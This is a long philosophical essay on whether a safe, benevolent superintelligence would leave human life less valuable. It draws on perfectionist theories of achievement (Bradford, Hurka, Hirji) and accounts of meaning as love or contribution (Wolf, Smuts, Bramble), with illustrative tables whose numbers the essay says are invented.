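# Would superintelligence make human life less valuable? Achievement, meaning and the case for going without it

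## The claim that superintelligence could leave human life with less value

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Most writing about it is about the danger of people losing control of it. Writers in a smaller, largely philosophical literature assume instead that the machines are safe and generous, and ask whether human life would be worth as much once such machines existed.

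Suppose a biologist has spent fifteen years trying to find out why a certain kind of cell stops dividing. One morning she asks a superintelligent machine, and by lunch she has the right answer, the experiments that confirm it, and a clearer explanation than she could have written. The machine also answers her next question and the ones she had been saving for her students, and it has already settled several better questions that had never occurred to her. Patients whom her work might have helped in twenty years get their treatment now. She keeps her salary and her laboratory, but nobody could learn anything from her work there that they could not have learned sooner from the machine.

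The claim is that she has lost something of real worth, and that when the same thing happens in every field, the loss could leave the world with less value despite everything the machines provide. Lederman (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, describes worthwhile discoveries as a scarce resource, like unexplored land. Once somebody has seen a territory, nobody else can be the first to see it. He also points out that the worry is older than computers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the modern use of the word "robot", a factory manager promises a world without poverty or labour, and his engineer replies that there was "something good in service".

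### A loss without a disaster

Most writing on the ethics of AI is about ways it could go wrong. Sharpe (2023), in *Challenging Utopia*, an undergraduate thesis, sorts these concerns into safety, social justice and the moral status of the machines. She then supposes that developers deal with all of them, so that the machines pursue human goals, everyone gets a just share of the benefits and nobody mistreats the machines. She calls the problem that remains the success paradox. People would have the results they wanted but could still be worse off, because they had also valued the process of achieving them.

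Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), the longest treatment of the subject, makes much the same assumption, that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and use it well. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the same title, calls the resulting problem an "existentialist" threat, as distinct from the existential threat in Bostrom's earlier work. The argument does not cover extinction, a machine takeover or a world in which a few owners keep the wealth, so raising these does not answer it, though they may well be more urgent. When a reader of his essay raised the fear of going without food or shelter, Lederman agreed that the distribution of the gains from AI was the more important practical question. He had written about the best case because so many people suspect that even that would be bad.

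The argument is about a hypothetical superintelligence, since nobody has yet built one. The effects of AI so far are smaller and partly in dispute. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, cites a Stanford study that found signs of AI displacing entry-level workers, while economists still disagree about whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. Scripter also cites a forecast by researchers at the AI Futures Project that AI systems could take over much of AI researchers' work in 2027. The date hardly matters to the question of value, and Lederman says that his dread would be the same if human redundancy were two hundred years away.

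### Final value, and value for whom

A biologist's answer to a question about cells has instrumental value, meaning it is good because of what it leads to, such as a treatment. The treatment is good because it restores health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes how such a chain has to end in something that is good for its own sake, or has final value. If a superintelligence produced the treatment without the biologist, whether anything of value was lost would depend on whether her work also had final value.

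Philosophers often use "intrinsic" and "final" interchangeably, but the difference matters here. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) distinguishes intrinsic value in G. E. Moore's sense, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which a thing has if it is valuable as an end. Several of the goods in this dispute are relational. Whether the biologist is the first to find something depends on whether anyone found it before her, and whether a village needs its nurse depends on who else could do the job. If only internal properties could make a thing good for its own sake, being first and being needed could not qualify, and a large part of the argument would fail. Its defenders therefore have to hold that a thing can be good as an end partly because of its relations to other things.

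What is good for a person can differ from what makes the world better. The Encyclopedia's example is a healthy villain, whose health is good for him though we may still think it bad that he has it. Similarly, the biologist's own life may go worse while the world improves because thousands of patients recover. It is also conceivable that everybody is healthier and more content than before, and no individual has any complaint, yet the world lacks something because human beings no longer discover anything. That view depends on the contentious claim that a world can be better or worse in a respect that is not better or worse for anyone in it. Writers on AI and meaning often move between the two kinds of value without saying so.

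### The post-instrumental condition

Bostrom distinguishes two worlds. In the first, a post-scarcity world, technology does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, as The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* summarises it. People no longer need jobs, but they still have reasons to do things, since getting fit takes exercise and learning Italian takes study. Bostrom considers the loss of purpose in this world a fairly superficial problem, which he calls shallow redundancy, and he thinks a culture that taught people to use their leisure well could deal with it.

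The post-instrumental condition goes further, in that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Bostrom calls this state deep redundancy, and most of his book is about it. Hammerton reports some of the book's examples, including tiny robots that condition the body during sleep and brain edits that give someone a skill without study. In The Independent, Bostrom says a machine could be so good a substitute for a parent that parents who took a turn would be "slightly harming" their child. Human effort would still matter for a few things, such as a child's drawing, which parents want because their child drew it.

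The difference limits what present experience can show. A retired man who runs every morning and looks after his grandchildren may have an excellent life without a job, but his running keeps his heart healthy and the grandchildren need looking after. His life is much stronger evidence about a world without paid work than about one in which neither activity would make any practical difference. But parts of the argument would apply before the world became fully post-instrumental. *All Play and No Work?* (O'Brien, 2025) is concerned with scientific and philosophical research and the creation of art, and machines that were better than humans only at those would raise the problem for the people who live by them.

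### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some final value lies in human striving, discovery and authorship, or in being needed.
2. Superintelligence would remove this value from human life or shrink it.
3. Nothing else in a world with superintelligence would make up for the loss.
4. So a world with superintelligence would contain less value than a world without it.
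5. So people should forgo superintelligence, or at least limit its role.

Lederman opposes "hardline pessimists", who he says accept something close to the first four steps, applied to work that meets other people's needs. None of the philosophers discussed below defends all five in this form, and they depart from the argument at different steps.

Hedonists reject this claim at once. Tasioulas (2024), in *Work and Play in the Shadow of AI*, defines hedonism as the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain ultimately make people better off. For a hedonist, the biologist's fifteen years were good to the extent that she enjoyed them or her results spared somebody pain, and the machine can provide more enjoyment and prevent more pain. On this view, her striving had no final value to lose. If redundancy made people miserable, a hedonist would count that as bad, but a superintelligence could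 treat the misery. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* starts from the premise that the worst that could happen to the inhabitants of a solved world is permanent, safe and varied bliss, with a feeling of deep meaning added if they want it.

Most philosophers who have asked what is good for its own sake have not been hedonists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Moore thought it absurd to prefer a world with nothing in it but pleasure to a world with slightly less pleasure that also held knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. This is a strong reply to hedonism, but it does little to support step 1, because a generous superintelligence would leave people with plenty of knowledge, love and beauty. The argument works only if striving or being needed is also good for its own sake. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of such goods, which the Encyclopedia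 reproduces, does include achievement, self-expression and adventure. But the entry for achievement is "power and experiences of achievement", and a machine might provide the experiences.

On desire theories, a life goes well when the person's desires come true, so whether superintelligence makes a life less valuable depends on what the person wants. The biologist has lost something if she wanted to find the answer herself, but a colleague who only wanted to know it has not. Bostrom supposes that human nature would also become fully malleable, in which case her desire to find it herself might not last.

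Perfectionists, who place the good in the excellent exercise of human capacities, accept step 1. So do those who think a meaningful life has to contribute something, and those who agree with Robert Nozick that it matters to do things as well as to have the experience of doing them. Lederman accepts half of it. He thinks that work which meets other people's needs is good in itself, but that being the first to discover something matters only for what it brings about, including the discoverer's joy and understanding. He also suspects that professional people mistake the values they were raised with for the fundamental values of human life. He quotes a similar thought from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that hunter-gatherers might have imagined life without hunting would be meaningless. The comparison ought to lower anybody's confidence in step 1, but it does not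 refute it, because hunters' descendants found other things to do that people needed, and in the post-instrumental condition there would be no such things to find.

Whether superintelligence would remove the value in question depends largely on whether that value requires people to be useful. The value of being needed plainly does. If what is good about nursing is that the patient would otherwise go without care, the good disappears when machines give better care to everyone, however the nurse feels about it. Understanding seems not to require usefulness, and the biologist may come to understand her cells better with the machine as a teacher. Defenders of games say the same of striving, because people can set themselves difficult goals that nobody needs them to reach. O'Brien rejects the retreat to games and gives two separate arguments for step 2. The first is that cheap machine research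 and art would weaken people's incentives to do such work, and the resulting loss of skill could be vast. The second is that even if people carried on, the mere existence of the machines would undermine the meaning and value of what they did. The first argument is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence could bear on it. The second would apply even in a world full of diligent amateur scientists, and only an argument about value can settle it.

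The argument depends most on step 3. Safe and generous machines are supposed to end most disease and drudgery, and the loss has to exceed all of that. Lederman and Bostrom both deny that it would. They concede that something may go missing, but think that love, beauty and pleasure could more than compensate. Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, reports an emerging consensus that human relationships are what will be left when machines can do everything else. Knell and Rüther (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, accept that a life without wage work loses particular sources of meaning and argue that it can still be meaningful enough. A believer in step 3 could agree with them, since "enough" may be less than before. Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not defend an account of how the sources of value in a life weigh against each other. The objection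 applies to both sides, because anyone who says that rich experience does or does not compensate for missing meaning needs such an account.

Scripter argues that some losses have no substitute. People find meaning in activities that their own history has made part of them, and a translator who loses her profession at fifty cannot just replace it with gardening. This is plausible for people who live through the transition. It gives less support to step 3 as a claim about the long run, because their grandchildren will have different histories. A loss that nothing can replace may also still be outweighed by other gains.

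Even if step 3 holds for human lives, step 4 does not follow, since a world may contain more than human lives. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* faults Bostrom for leaving out the beings other than present-day humans who would probably make up most of such a future's population. Any achievements of theirs would count towards the value of the world.

O'Brien argues only that there is a prima facie reason to slow the development of AI, meaning a reason in favour that other reasons may defeat. Steps 1 and 2, if sound, are enough to support this conclusion because they establish that something of value would be lost. They might also be enough to justify limiting the role of machines, provided the limit preserved most of the benefits. Justifying permanent renunciation of superintelligence, however, requires the net loss in step 4.

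Even if superintelligence left human life with less value overall, that would not settle what to do. In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) consider how a society might protect meaningful work from AI. They think halting AI completely would be unfeasible, and too demanding given what people can expect to gain from it. Their objection to preserving human roles by policy is more awkward for defenders of step 5, because it applies even if such a policy could be carried out. People in the protected roles would know they held them only because a rule kept machines out, and Cordasco and Véliz doubt that anyone could build self-esteem on that.

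## Perfectionism: the value of excellence and difficult achievement

Perfectionists have the most direct reason to accept step 1 of the argument, that some final value lies in striving, discovery and authorship. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, counts Plato, Aristotle, Marx and Nietzsche among them. Perfectionists think certain things, typically knowledge, moral virtue, the appreciation of beauty and success in difficult goals, are good whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. They can therefore accept that the biologist is happier since the machine arrived and still think her life has become worse in one respect.

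### Human nature or the best things in life

Perfectionists disagree about why these things are good. In *Perfectionism*, Hurka (1993) starts from the properties that are essential to human beings as living things. He holds that these are a certain kind of body, theoretical reason, which people use to form beliefs, and practical reason, which they use to pursue goals. The good, on his view, is to develop these properties to a high degree. Someone who develops theoretical reason far enough has many justified and connected true beliefs, and so has knowledge. Someone who does the same with practical reason achieves goals that she had good grounds for expecting to reach.

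Other writers describe perfectionism without referring to human nature. John Rawls, in 1971, described it as a demand for "human excellence in art, science and culture", and Derek Parfit, in 1986, wrote of "the best things in life". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), each approach has a difficulty. Hurka has to say which properties are central to human nature, and critics doubt that any such account both gives plausible results and explains them. Those who start from the best things in life have to explain why these things, and not others, belong on the list.

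What a superintelligence could take away depends on which approach is right. If the good is the development of human nature, no machine can have it for someone else. A mathematician's reason does not develop when a machine proves a theorem, just as her muscles do not develop when a crane lifts a beam. But the machine does not stop her from developing her reason, so any loss must come about indirectly, for instance because she gives up. If the good is the existence of excellent art and science, superintelligence might bring about far more of it than people ever have, provided that a machine's excellence counts, which is disputed. The worry about loss is most natural for a perfectionist who finds the good in what people do.

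### What counts as an achievement

The most detailed theory of this kind is in Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015), which she summarises in the blog series *Featured Philosop-her* (Bradford 2016). For Bradford, an achievement is a process that ends in a product. The product may be a separate thing, like a novel, or the activity itself, like a musical performance, and it need not have any value. Climbing Mount Everest is a great achievement, even though being at the top has no value in itself and a helicopter can put someone there. Bradford concludes that an achievement's value cannot be just the value of its product, because then climbers who could have flown would be wasting their effort.

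An acorn's growth into an oak is also a process that ends in a product, so she adds that the process has to be difficult and that the person has to bring about the product competently.

Bradford defines difficulty as effort. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has only one arm, but not for most people. Complexity matters only if it makes a task take effort. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein 2016) reports two of her examples. A conversation in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead for a few minutes is simple but difficult. Only effort above a certain intensity counts, because otherwise a task that took slight effort for long enough would be more difficult than one that took an hour of very intense effort. This intensity threshold is higher for marathons than for board games.

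Competence is, roughly, knowing what one is doing. Someone who unwittingly stumbles on a cure for cancer has not achieved anything great, however many lives the cure saves. In the book, Bradford defines competence as having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions cause the product, where beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more. Luck can still play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin.

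By these standards, the biologist who put her question to the machine achieved almost nothing. She made little effort and knew almost nothing about how the answer came about except that she had asked for it. A review of Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses a similar case. A person who has written a dissertation has something she would lack if she had got the same knowledge from a magic pill. A superintelligence could work much like that pill.

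Since people generally avoid difficulty when they can, Bradford has to explain how it could be good. She looks for capacities that nearly all people exercise, that they can hardly avoid exercising, and whose exercise seems worthwhile. Every perfectionist includes reason, and Bradford adds the will, the capacity to carry out a choice by persevering. Difficult activities take effort, and making an effort exercises the will, so a difficult activity has some value even if nothing useful comes of it. Competence exercises reason. Because an achievement exercises both in a single process, Bradford thinks it is worth more than the same amounts of will and reason exercised separately.

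She also appeals to hobbies. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily get better, and how they choose to spend their free time suggests what they think is worth doing for its own sake. She accepts the awkward consequence that washing all one's clothes with a washboard would be an achievement. She says nobody should do it, because there are more valuable achievements to pursue, such as raising a family, and because obligations to other people often matter more. In a post-instrumental world, machines would meet most of those obligations, so her second reason would largely disappear.

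### Two novelists and a machine

*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) retells Bradford's main example, which is about two novelists. Smith writes a novel in the usual way, with some frustrating periods and some enjoyable ones. Jones writes an equally good one while losing his wife, his house and his dog, struggling with his mental health and finding the writing agonising. Bradford thinks Jones's is clearly the greater achievement. Because the novels are equally good, she argues, the extra value must come from the difficulty.

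Bradford gives no numbers for this case, so the ones here are invented. Suppose Smith's and Jones's novels are each worth 10 points as products, the difficulty is 2 for Smith and 8 for Jones, and each unit of difficulty adds half a point. Suppose also that a third novelist, Patel, works with a superintelligence that plots, drafts and revises while she chooses between versions. Her novel is worth 15 points as a product, but its difficulty is only 1.

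| Novel | Product | Difficulty | Value added by difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 10 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Jones | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Patel, with the machine | 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 15.5 |

Patel's novel has the highest total and the smallest human part. If she had only asked the machine for a novel, the total would still have been 15, although no human would have achieved anything. Someone who adds up both kinds of value can therefore agree that machines would take over nearly all the authorship and conclude that the world would be better for it.

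This result depends on adding half a point per unit of difficulty. If each unit added a full point, Jones would have 18 and Patel 16. Jones overtakes Patel at about 0.71 points per unit. Bradford's theory does not specify the rate. She says that difficulty is not the most important or valuable thing, which fits a low rate better than a high one but is compatible with either.

Bradford counts only effort above a threshold of intensity, so if Patel never tried very hard, a year of pleasant afternoons spent on her novel would count for nothing, and the novel might not be an achievement at all. Hurka (2024) rejects such thresholds because they imply that many efforts just below the line are together worth less than one just above it. He prefers to say that every competent success has at least some value. If he is right, a world of people like Patel would contain many small achievements, whereas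 on Bradford's theory it might contain none.

### The case for a net loss

In the sums above, good prose and human effort are interchangeable. A perfectionist who believes superintelligence would bring a net loss must either deny this or give human achievement much more weight.

The achievements most at risk from superintelligence may be the most valuable ones. In his Oxford lecture, Hurka argues that achievements are more significant when their goals have greater extent, meaning that they involve more times, places and objects, and perhaps especially more people. He thinks this may explain why Aristotle took political leadership as the model of an active life, and why it is good to continue a tradition that others began and keep it available for those who come later. Goals that affect many people are also the most likely to pass to a superintelligence, because doing them well matters most.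 People could still pursue long, hard private goals, such as standing on a distant mountain two years from now, and Hurka sees some value in the remoteness of such a goal. But many of the goals left to them would be smaller in scope.

Hurka also requires that a person's competence help to explain her success. If the biologist ran her own experiments while the machine silently corrected every serious mistake, she would get the right result, but the machine's competence would explain it better than hers. So a protective superintelligence could spoil achievements without taking anyone's work away.

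Two further points in Hurka's theory make the loss look smaller. First, he thinks value grows more slowly than extent. He says the value of knowing ever more general truths has to diminish and have an upper limit, and he treats achievement as broadly parallel. A cure that helps millions would then not be thousands of times as good an achievement as one that helps a village. Second, Hurka values knowledge alongside achievement, and he thinks a truth is more worth knowing the more of the world it covers and the more other truths a person has used it to explain. People taught by a superintelligence might know far more of such truths than they do now, and perfectionists would have to weigh this gain against the lost achievements.

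It also matters whose excellence counts. In his 1993 book Hurka proposes that people should aim at the greatest development of all human beings at all times. By that measure, machines that relieved poverty, illness and drudgery would have a lot in their favour, since these keep many people from developing much at all. Nietzsche, on a common reading, gave weight only to the excellence of a few great individuals such as Socrates or Goethe. Anyone who agrees with him should be alarmed, because machines would take over the great works and discoveries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes intermediate views, on which greater perfections count for more than lesser ones, so that a life with twice as much perfection may have more than twice the value. The more weight a perfectionist gives to the highest achievements, the more likely a net loss becomes, mainly in the lives of the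 few people who could have reached them.

If achievement has only finitely more weight than pleasure, enough pleasure could make up for any loss of achievement. Hurka (2019) raises this problem for pluralists who count both pleasure and objective goods. Their ideal life might contain nothing but mindless pleasures, if the pleasures were intense enough. Parfit suggested a way to rule out such results when writing about population size. Simply adding up value there leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough number of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller number with excellent lives. To avoid it, he proposed that a change may be for the worse, even if it brings a great net benefit, when it involves "the loss of one of the best things in life". Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical because it works like the order of a dictionary,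 where every word beginning with *a* comes before every word beginning with *b*, whatever letters follow.

This gives perfectionists their strongest argument that superintelligence would make human life less valuable. Suppose a great human discovery were worth a million days of comfort. Machines that gave comfort to everyone on earth would make up for its loss in a morning. If great discoveries had lexical priority, no number of comfortable days would make up for it. Perfectionists could then establish step 3 of the argument by showing that human discovery is one of the best things in life and that superintelligence would end it. They wouldn't need to say how many points a unit of difficulty adds.

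Parfit allowed that giving the best things absolute priority over lesser goods is open to counterexample. Seeing a Picasso may be better than seeing a Braque, but it is hard to believe that it is infinitely better, and a series of such small steps leads from the best things to quite ordinary ones. If the best things are only some large, finite number of times more valuable, the counterexample disappears, but enough lesser goods could then compensate for losing the best ones.

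Parfit's principle could also count against forgoing superintelligence. The Picasso example is about looking at pictures, and a machine that painted better than Picasso would add to the best experiences open to people. Thomas Nagel, another defender of excellence, thinks no egalitarianism can be right if it would let haute cuisine and exquisite houses disappear because not everyone can have them. A superintelligence could provide them for everyone, so if such things are among the best in life, refusing to build one would deprive people of them. The pessimist's conclusion follows from Parfit's principle only if making and discovering rank above experiencing and knowing, and the principle gives no reason to think they do.

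### The brother and sister poets

Bradford's theory makes obstacles a source of value, which has a strange implication for a world in which machines remove them. Hirji, who agrees with Bradford that achievements are valuable for their own sake, thinks it is a mistake to value obstacles in this way. She adapts an example from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*. William and Judith are brother and sister in Elizabethan England, equally gifted and passionate about poetry. William goes to grammar school and pursues his writing in London. Judith faces household chores, discouragement and a forced marriage, and manages only to scribble sonnets on scraps of paper. William writes some of the most enduring works in Western literature, while Judith's sonnets are middling.

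Bradford distinguishes an achievement's essential value, which comes from the exercise of will and reason, from its overall value, to which the product also contributes. If Judith had to try harder than William, her achievement has more essential value than his. It even has more than it would have had if her life had been easier and her poems much better. Hirji thinks this is the wrong result, because Judith's circumstances prevented her from achieving what she otherwise could have.

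Bradford replies that William's poems have delighted readers for centuries, so the overall value of his achievement can be greater, and she doubts that people's intuitions cleanly separate overall value from essential value. She adds that there is something deeply impressive about Judith's writing anything at all. Hirji then supposes, for simplicity, that both try equally hard, and finds that the problem remains. William's effort goes into drafting and revising, while much of Judith's goes into finding time and convincing herself that her writing is not a trivial distraction. Her achievement is largely psychological, not the creative one she was capable of, and measuring effort alone misses this difference.

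Hirji adds the case of a violinist who, after months of practice, plays an extremely complex piece with ease. On Bradford's account the performance is not an achievement for him, because it takes him no great effort. Hirji thinks the ease is part of the achievement, since it shows how far he has developed his skill. Instead of difficulty, she proposes requiring that the activity "tests the limit" of one of a person's valuable capacities. These include creativity, physical ability, practical and theoretical reason, and plausibly the will. This often involves effort, but some capacities are fully realised only in an excellent product, and others only when the person acts with ease.

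Hirji does not write about AI, but her change to the theory matters here. If machines did the housework and taught anyone who asked, they would remove the obstacles that kept Judith from writing while leaving a good sonnet as hard to write as before. On Hirji's theory this would be a gain in human achievement, whereas on Bradford's, Judith would lose some essential value unless she put correspondingly more effort into her poems. Patel does badly on both theories. Her novel is the best of the three, but choosing between a machine's drafts probably does not test the limits of her creativity.

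Other capacities may be less secure than Judith's. Hirji describes a scientist who cannot fully express her ability because a jealous colleague contaminates her samples, and she fails to find a cure. It is unclear whether a scientist would be in a similar position in a post-instrumental world, where machines would already have found every cure. She could still work out a cure for herself, and doing so might test her reason just as much as it would have without the machines. If so, she can develop her capacities as far as ever, but she loses the chance to be first or to be useful. Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly finds little reason to think that superhuman Go programs in themselves make human play less valuable.

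### Success and the exercise of capacities

Hirji's objection leaves the perfectionist framework in place, but von Kriegstein's *Perfection and Success* attacks a common argument for the framework itself. Perfectionists such as Bradford support their theory by arguing that it explains why the things usually listed as goods, including knowledge and achievement, are good. On their theory, all of these goods are exercises of central human capacities. Von Kriegstein replies that this does not even explain the value of achievement, because achievement requires success, and a person can exercise her capacities to the full and still fail through bad luck.

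He imagines two young women who apply to the same university in successive years with equally outstanding records. The first gets in, and the second is rejected only because the university has set aside unusually many places that year for the women's rowing team. The first woman's admission is an achievement and the second woman's rejection is a competent failure, so in this respect the first life is going better. But both women have exercised their capacities equally well.

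Perfectionists could say that the competent failure was just as good, but most people think success is better, even when only luck makes the difference. In his 1993 book, Hurka suggested that human beings are essentially situated in the world, so successful relations with it are part of their perfection. Von Kriegstein objects that people whose plans fail are just as situated in the world as people whose plans succeed. Bradford and the philosopher George Sher hold that human capacities have built-in goals, such as truth for theoretical reason, and that exercising a capacity fully means reaching its goal. Von Kriegstein doubts that they have shown the goals to be knowledge and achievement. Even if they had, a person might exercise a capacity equally well without reaching its goal, as the two applicants did. He thinks perfectionists can always adjust their theory until it gives the right list,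 but then its agreement with the list is no evidence for it.

The biologist is a case of this kind, since she worked hard and competently for fifteen years before a machine found the answer first. If the good lies in exercising one's capacities, those years had their full value whatever the machine did afterwards. Superintelligence would then be a threat only if it led people to stop trying. If success matters as well, the machine did deprive her of something, but the principle that people should develop their capacities does not explain why success is valuable.

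Von Kriegstein does not claim to have refuted perfectionism. Someone who finds it plausible in its own right that a good life develops human nature can go on believing it, though von Kriegstein finds it only somewhat plausible. He points out that if people discovered that discriminating against outsiders was a central human capacity, few would conclude that exercising it was good. Without appealing to human nature, a defender of step 1 could also claim directly, in the manner of Rawls and Parfit, that successful achievement is one of the things that make life good. Most people would probably agree, but this would give Lederman, who denies that being first has final value, no new reason to change his mind.

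## Meaning as contribution: the value of being needed

Lederman denies that being the first to discover something matters in itself, but on his view the biologist would still lose something good for its own sake, because patients would no longer need her work. He calls work that others need "service", a term that includes banking as well as nursing.

Lederman finds the idea in two older writers. Marx wrote in notebooks from 1844 that people who produce things for others come to recognise the other person in themselves, and so become fully self-conscious. As Lederman reads him, this is how people realise their nature, so nobody could become fully human in a world that needed nobody's work. Alquist, the engineer in Čapek's play, praises service as well as "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness". People can serve others without much toil, as a woman does when she keeps her neighbour's spare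 key and lets the plumber in. They can also toil without serving anyone, for example by digging holes and filling them in again. In a post-instrumental world, people who valued toil could still toil, but their work would be of no use to anybody.

Being needed is an awkward thing to value because it requires somebody else to lack something. Lederman thinks hardly any narcissism could be stranger than mourning the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. That is a good reason not to keep anyone ill for the sake of doctors, but it does not show that doctors lose nothing when disease ends. Courage requires danger, and someone who would never start a fire can still admire firefighters and recognize that an admirable kind of life would disappear if there were no more fires.

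### Meaning, happiness and achievement

Philosophers usually discuss this good under the heading of meaning in life. Woodard, in *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, says most of them treat meaning as a final value distinct from all others, and thinks it is hard to defend the view that it is both. Other writers most often argue with Susan Wolf's account. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, starts from things she does for people she loves. She spends a depressing hour in hospital with her brother, who is irritable and in pain, risks her back getting a friend's sofa down two flights of stairs, and stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter. She does these things out of love, not because she believes they make her own life more comfortable or that duty requires them. She thinks people can love philosophy, music or a garden in much the same way, and work at them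 for the sake of something outside themselves.

She proposes that meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. Someone who is bored by everything she does has no meaning in her life, however useful she is. Someone who happily smokes cannabis all day or lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand has none either, because the object of the love is not worthy of it. The engagement must also be active. One has to create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise affirm what one loves, so approving of music from a distance is not enough.

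Meaning differs from both happiness and achievement. Much of what people love, such as caring for a sick friend, brings them stress and pain, while a roller coaster gives intense pleasure and no meaning. On Bradford's theory, a climber who hated mountains and climbed Everest to win a bet would have achieved a great deal, but on Wolf's account the climb would give her life little meaning. Sitting with a dying friend takes no special skill and produces nothing, but it can be among the most meaningful things a person does.

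Wolf tests her account on Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and put a substance in his veins that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this turned a terrible life into a good one. Wolf disagrees, because the task is as futile as before. Sisyphus may even be worse off, since he now either sees something in the stone that is not there or has become too dull to notice what is missing. In Bostrom's solved world, people could change their own natures at will. A machine that made idle people content by altering what they love would do for them what the gods did for Sisyphus, and on Wolf's account that would not give their lives meaning.

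If Wolf is right, much of life's meaning would survive in a post-instrumental world. She thinks people need to serve something whose value does not come from them, but it need not be greater than they are, and a single frail parent is enough. Brothers, friends, music and philosophy would all be as worthy of love as they are now. People would lose some ways of engaging with them, since machines would do the protecting and most of the promoting. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* quotes a later definition in which Wolf requires a person to be "at least somewhat successfully engaged" in valuable projects, and people could succeed at playing the cello whatever machines could do. But she also says that a life of endless crosswords or sudoku has no meaning, while philosophy and basketball have value of their own. How much meaning remained would depend on whether people's pastimes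 were more like sudoku or more like philosophy and basketball.

### Meaning as making the world better

A rival group of philosophers leave love out of their accounts of meaning. Smuts (2013), in *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life*, holds that a life is meaningful to the extent that it promotes the good. His main example is George Bailey in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who is about to kill himself because he thinks his life has come to nothing, until an angel shows him how much worse his town would have been without him. Smuts points out that George's life was already full of meaning while he was in despair, so a person's life can have meaning even if he doesn't feel fulfilled or know about the good he has done.

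Wolf imagined a Sisyphus whose rolling stone, unknown to him, frightened off vultures that would have spread terror and disease in a nearby community. She thought it absurd to call his life meaningful for that reason. Smuts accepts that it would be meaningful to some degree, but doubts that it would be worth living. According to *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Meaning in Life*, Daan Evers and Gerlinde Emma van Smeden have since defended Wolf's position against him, and the dispute continues. In *Consequentialism, Welfarism, and Meaning in Life*, Stevenson (2024) takes the view, narrower than Smuts's, that a life gets meaning only from promoting or protecting the well-being of others.

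Superintelligence is a bigger threat to meaning on these views than on Wolf's, because it would bring about nearly all the good that people now bring about for each other. Instructing the superintelligence would not restore much of that meaning. Smuts discusses Nozick's "results machine", which produces any result its user could have produced. He doubts that someone who pressed the button would be causally responsible for the results in the relevant sense, and thinks that pressing it would usually be too easy to count as an achievement anyway. Smuts also thinks that meaning and well-being are separate goods, so people in a post-instrumental world might be as well off as anyone could be and still have lives with little meaning.

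### A doctor and a better machine

Suppose a hundred people catch the same deadly infection and one doctor treats them all, saving 90. Without her, a machine would have treated them and saved 95. Her gross contribution, the good that came about through her, is 90 lives. Her counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her, is 90 − 95 = −5 lives.

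| If she had not treated them | Saved by her | Saved without her | Counterfactual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would have come | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| A colleague would have done it | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| The machine would have done it | 90 | 95 | −5 |

She does exactly the same things for the same patients in every row. The colleague's row is already common, since many people do useful work that somebody else would have done about as well. Wolf (2010), in *Good-for-Nothings*, gives the example of American dermatologists. So many doctors want to join the specialty that if one of them had chosen another, someone just as competent would have taken her place. Wolf says that such a doctor is good for her patients in the Ordinary Sense, since she cures their eczema, but not in the Robust Sense, because they would have been no worse off without her. A superintelligence would put everyone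 in this position, and many people's contributions would fall below zero because it would do their work better.

For Smuts, what matters is the 90 people the doctor saved, and it makes no difference whether the same good would have come about anyway. Bramble (2015), in *Consequentialism about Meaning in Life*, holds by contrast that a life was meaningful as a whole if and only if the world was, or will be, better in some way because the person existed. Suppose nothing else in the doctor's life had any effect on the world. Five more people are dead because of her, so her life would seem to have had no meaning. But Bramble requires only that the world be better "in some way", and it is if she saved even one person the machine would have lost. If one such improvement is enough, though, almost every life will pass the test, including some very bad ones.

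On Wolf's account neither figure settles the matter. The doctor loves her work, her patients are worth caring about, and she treats them with a good deal of success. Her love causes the problem, because Wolf says that when people act for someone they love, the other person's good gives them their reason to act. A doctor who cares about her patients like this and knows about the machine has a very strong reason to hand them over to it. If she keeps them in order to keep a meaningful job, she is no longer acting for their sake. Smuts would have to accept something similar, because he also counts the moral worth of what a person does, and a doctor who knowingly kept the machine away from her patients would have a serious wrong to set against the 90.

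### Two rescuers

Wolf also describes a man who jumps into the sea and saves a drowning child. She thinks it would be appallingly ungrateful for the child's parents to tell him that somebody else would have done it anyway, even if that were true. In that case his counterfactual contribution would be zero, but he would still have saved the child's life.

The counterfactual reading does even worse with two rescuers who act together. Suppose Ana and Ben reach the child at the same moment and pull him in, though either could have managed alone. The child would have drowned if neither had been there, but he would have lived if only one had, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero. If meaning followed counterfactual contribution, neither would have gained any from the rescue. Someone could reply that the pair saved one life and each should get half the credit, but this gives up the idea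 that a person's contribution is whatever would have been missing without her.

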